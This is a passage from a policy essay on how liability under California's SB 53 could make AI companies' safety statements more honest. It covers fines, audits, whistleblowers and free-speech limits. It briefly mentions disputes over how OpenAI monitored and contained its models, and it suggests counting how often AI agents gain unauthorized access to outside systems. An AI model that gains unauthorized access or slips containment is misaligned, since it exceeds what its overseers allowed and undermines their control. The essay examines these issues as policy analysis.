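If a company were equally likely to have to pay under either law, Section 11 would deter lies worth about 8,000 times as much to the company as those SB 53 would deter. The real difference is smaller, because most securities suits settle for a fraction of the possible damages, and companies don't have to pay for any part of a loss they can show had another cause. Even so, a company has far more reason to check a sentence in its registration statement than the same sentence in a system card.

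SB 53 could also cost a company more than the table suggests if one lie produces many violations. The law doesn't specify whether an executive who repeats a false claim in ten interviews has broken it once or ten times. Penalties under other laws show how much the count can matter. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law.

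The calculation leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine. Suppose a lie would gain a company $5 million and there is a 10% chance that a court exposes it. A $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of lying. But if the company would also lose $60 million of business from customers after the ruling, the expected cost rises to $6.1 million, which is more than the lie would gain. A ruling with a small fine can therefore lead to a much larger penalty from customers, as long as the ruling is clear and they care about it.

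Legal fees, court orders and the departure of disillusioned staff would also discourage executives from lying. But executives may underestimate their chances of getting caught, and penalties that arrive years later deter them less. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1 million penalty due in five years is equivalent to about $620,000 today.

### Would executives just stay quiet?

Past legal changes in the United States suggest that companies say less when speaking becomes riskier. Whether this helps listeners depends on which companies say less.

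The executives in this example vouch for 95% of working safeguards and 80% of failing ones. Suppose half of their false assurances are lies and the other half are sincere mistakes. The table shows what happens if liability stops the lies, frightens half of the sincere executives into silence, or does both, assuming that working and failing safeguards are equally common.

| Effect of liability | Vouch for working safeguards | Vouch for failing safeguards | Chance it works if they vouch for it | Chance it works if they don't |
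|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Lies stop | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Lies stop and half of the sincere go quiet | 47.5% | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Lies continue and half of the sincere go quiet | 47.5% | 60% | 44% | 57% |

If the lies stop, reassurances become more believable even when half of the honest executives also stop talking, though listeners hear fewer reassurances and learn less from silence. The outcome is much worse in the last row, where the penalty silences careful executives but not liars. A safeguard is then more likely to work when nobody vouches for it than when someone does.

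SB 53's fine is small enough for a liar to ignore, but a cautious lawyer might still advise executives not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure honest executives, but they may worry about having to prove in court that their statements were reasonable.

The law also limits how much a company can withhold. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information that would threaten security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted document for five years. The law doesn't require executives to discuss risk on podcasts or in essays, where many of the most candid warnings have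 appeared.

Liability for false statements may not be the main reason to avoid giving warnings. Executives' warnings can also be quoted against their companies in a suit about the danger itself, as they are in the one brought by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofit groups. Repealing every rule against false statements wouldn't remove that risk. A rule that kept a company's good-faith warnings out of court might, but it would also deprive injured people of good evidence.

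### Would they become vaguer?

Companies can also keep making statements but leave them too vague for a court to test, and Pao and colleagues' advice to use plain, non-technical language already encourages this. Listeners can treat vagueness as a bad sign when a competitor publishes a specific result. But if every company receives the same legal advice, they will all become vague, and listeners will have no specific result to compare them against.

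Required disclosures can make vague statements riskier, because the more a company has to disclose about its practices, the harder it is to make broad positive claims that are consistent with those disclosures. Pao and colleagues give the example of a company whose transparency report describes an incident reporting system for one family of models. If its chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust reporting across all its AI systems, the report is evidence that the statement is misleading.

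SB 53 also leaves companies a lot of freedom. The assembly committee observed that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A developer could comply with a summary that is accurate but too general to compare with anyone else's.

### Sincere mistakes

Even if liability stopped every lie in the table's example, executives would still vouch for 40% of failing safeguards because they believe the safeguards work. A listener could then be at most 70% confident that a safeguard works when an executive vouches for it. If better testing also caught half of those sincere mistakes, executives would vouch for only 20% of failing safeguards, and the listener could be 83% confident.

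SB 53's requirement that a statement be reasonable gives companies some incentive to test better, because a company that reassures people without having looked for problems may find it hard to argue that its statement was reasonable. Under a rule that punishes only knowing or reckless falsehoods, a company can reduce its legal risk by learning less about its models.

Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable testing, which could be difficult for a technology with few agreed standards. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI said it had used indirect tests of the model's independence and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results. If OpenAI turned out to be wrong, it could still argue that it had followed a sensible process with the best methods available.

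Following the rest of the industry might not be a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court found that the owner should have installed it, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly decide that an AI company should have run an inexpensive test that no competitor ran. The tugboat case was about careless conduct, so judges might not apply it in the same way to false statements.

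Even this stricter standard would rarely catch overconfidence like that of the finance chiefs, because it became visible only over a long series of forecasts, and a court usually considers one statement at a time.

### Claims that nobody can test in time

An executive who wrongly says that a model can't cause a catastrophe may never face a penalty, because the claim will look correct unless a catastrophe happens. If one does, a $1 million fine will be trivial compared with the damage, and the company may no longer exist.

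Nuclear power raises the same difficulty. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits US nuclear operators' liability to the maximum insurance available to the industry, although a serious accident could cost far more. A rule that applies only after a disaster cannot make the operator pay for all of the damage.

Courts can judge safety claims before a catastrophe happens, because most claims about future safety rest on claims about the present. California, for example, is challenging what OpenAI said about how it monitored and contained its models. Records from July 2026 can confirm or disprove those statements.

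Liability would make safety statements more informative only for the parts of a claim that can be checked against evidence. If an executive describes the tests accurately but then concludes too confidently that a much more powerful model will be safe, a court may not find any false statement.

### Protecting specific claims

A legislature could discourage vagueness by creating a safe harbor only for statements that include a number, a date and a description of the test. A company that wrote "we expect this filter to block 95% to 99% of attacks in the next outside test" would not be liable if the filter blocked only 90%, provided the company had an honest and documented basis for the forecast.

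Suppose a specific claim like this brings expected legal costs of $500,000, even if it is honest, while a vague one brings none. Customers would pay the company an extra $300,000 for the specific claim. Without the safe harbor, the company would lose $200,000 by making the claim. If the safe harbor cuts the expected legal costs to $100,000, the company would gain $200,000.

If customers weren't willing to pay extra, the company would still be vague. Denying vague statements the safe harbor wouldn't change that, since courts already dismiss most claims over them as puffery. Legislators could require the specific figures or make vague reassurances riskier, but the second option would require judges to decide whether a company really takes safety seriously.

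The safe harbor would also encourage companies to choose easy tests. A filter might block 99% of the attacks in an old public collection but only 60% of those a skilled attacker would try. Letting an outside body choose the test would prevent the worst cases, as would requiring companies to forecast results for attacks they hadn't seen.

Companies that are consistently too confident could lose the safe harbor. Suppose each company gives 80% ranges for 20 separate test results and loses the safe harbor if 12 or fewer fall within them. A well-calibrated company would have about a 3% chance of losing it. One as overconfident as the finance chiefs, whose ranges contained the result 36% of the time, would have a 99% chance. These figures assume the results are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same mistake affected many tests. But the rule would give sincere executives a reason to widen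 their ranges without requiring anyone to prove they had lied.

### Corrections and track records

SB 53 requires a company to publish changes to its safety framework, but it imposes no general duty to correct past statements that turn out to be false. A developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report.

A duty to correct could require a company to publish a correction within 30 days of discovering that a safety statement was wrong. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, and the company disclosed the gap in August. If Anthropic knew by April that its earlier statements had given people the wrong impression, such a rule would have led to a correction about three months sooner.

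The duty to correct a false statement should begin when the company discovers the mistake, so that an honest company doesn't break it simply by being wrong. This gives companies a reason to avoid discovering mistakes, so the duty would work better with some outside testing.

Companies could also be required to publish an annual list of their past safety forecasts and how each turned out. Current law does little to help listeners check such forecasts. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents, but it must combine and anonymize the data, so readers may learn whether incidents are increasing across the industry but not which companies' reassurances to doubt.

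Chakravorti, who proposed the "Public Risk Statement", points out that Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a type of company that must report periodically on how it has served those materially affected by its conduct. He links to criticism that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A comparison of past safety claims with outcomes would fit in such a report, though not every AI company has this legal form.

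Companies could easily avoid a track record requirement if they chose which forecasts to make, since a company that never gave a number would have nothing to list. A better rule would have a regulator ask every large developer the same few questions each year, such as how many times its agents will gain unauthorized access to outside systems, and publish the answers after the year ended. The regulator would need some way to check how many incidents occurred, since a company that monitored its agents poorly would report fewer.

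### Auditors

In the deterrence calculation, raising a liar's chance of being fined from 10% to 50% has the same effect as making the fine five times larger. An audit can raise that chance without increasing the fine for an honest company that a court wrongly finds liable. It can also catch sincere mistakes before an executive repeats them in public, which a fine for lying would not do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, a delay intended to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

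Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to document their safety work in detail and let outsiders validate it. Their model is aviation software, whose developers must keep records throughout a program's life for regulators to audit. They also suggest certification by a federal body, possibly rewarding companies that adopt rigorous safety standards with a cap on liability. The cap could persuade companies to open their records, but it would also weaken the threat of having to pay for a disaster, so it makes sense only if the certification is demanding.

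Nuclear power also shows how certification can go wrong. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Operators could satisfy formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. An AI auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its own procedures could miss similar problems.

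The federal government has also asked for auditors, but only through voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards.

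These auditors would make public statements more informative if they compared what executives said with the companies' internal records and published any serious differences. Checking that a company has a safety team and a list of procedures would help much less. Who can dismiss the auditors also matters, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditors has some power to replace a critical one.

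### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose a false statement without waiting for an audit. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain staff who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so it also protects these staff when they report one. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

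The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although contractors often test models. The new protection also doesn't cover statements made directly to the public. Jacob Coxon, who criticized his employers on X after resigning, might have been unprotected both because his job was training models and because he spoke directly to the public. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations to the authorities.

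SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers either. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. A single SB 53 violation would never qualify under that rule, because the maximum fine is $1 million. Without the threshold, a 30% reward would still be at most $300,000, which may not tempt a researcher whose stock in the company is worth millions. Higher penalties would make rewards more effective as well as deterring lies directly.

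Companies could respond to all these rules by writing less down. If quarterly summaries for directors can later show what the directors knew, as in Connecticut, managers may encourage staff to raise concerns in person. SB 53 counters this to some extent by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. They must also share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with an officer or director whom the report accuses.

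### Free speech limits

The First Amendment restricts what US governments can do about false statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military honors, so governments can't always punish a statement just because it's false. They have much more freedom to punish fraud and misleading commercial speech.

California's courts have interpreted commercial speech broadly. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's public defense of conditions in the factories that made its shoes, even though the company was responding to a political controversy. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own operations that could influence its customers. An AI company's description of its safeguards would probably count as commercial speech for the same reason.

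An essay that urges Congress to slow AI development is closer to political speech, which has the strongest protection. SB 53's ban covers statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so a company might challenge it if the state applied it to an executive's prediction in an essay like Amodei's. The state would be much more likely to win a case over a false statement about which tests the company had run.

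Disclosure requirements raise a different constitutional question because they force a company to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't require social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the law made them express opinions on controversial subjects. Requiring executives to publish a probability of human extinction could face the same objection. Requiring them to report how many of last year's forecasts came true should be easier to defend, because the answer is factual.

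xAI is already fighting another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of it as an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability, according to Pao and colleagues. xAI has appealed, and the outcome could affect how much states can make AI companies reveal about safety as well.
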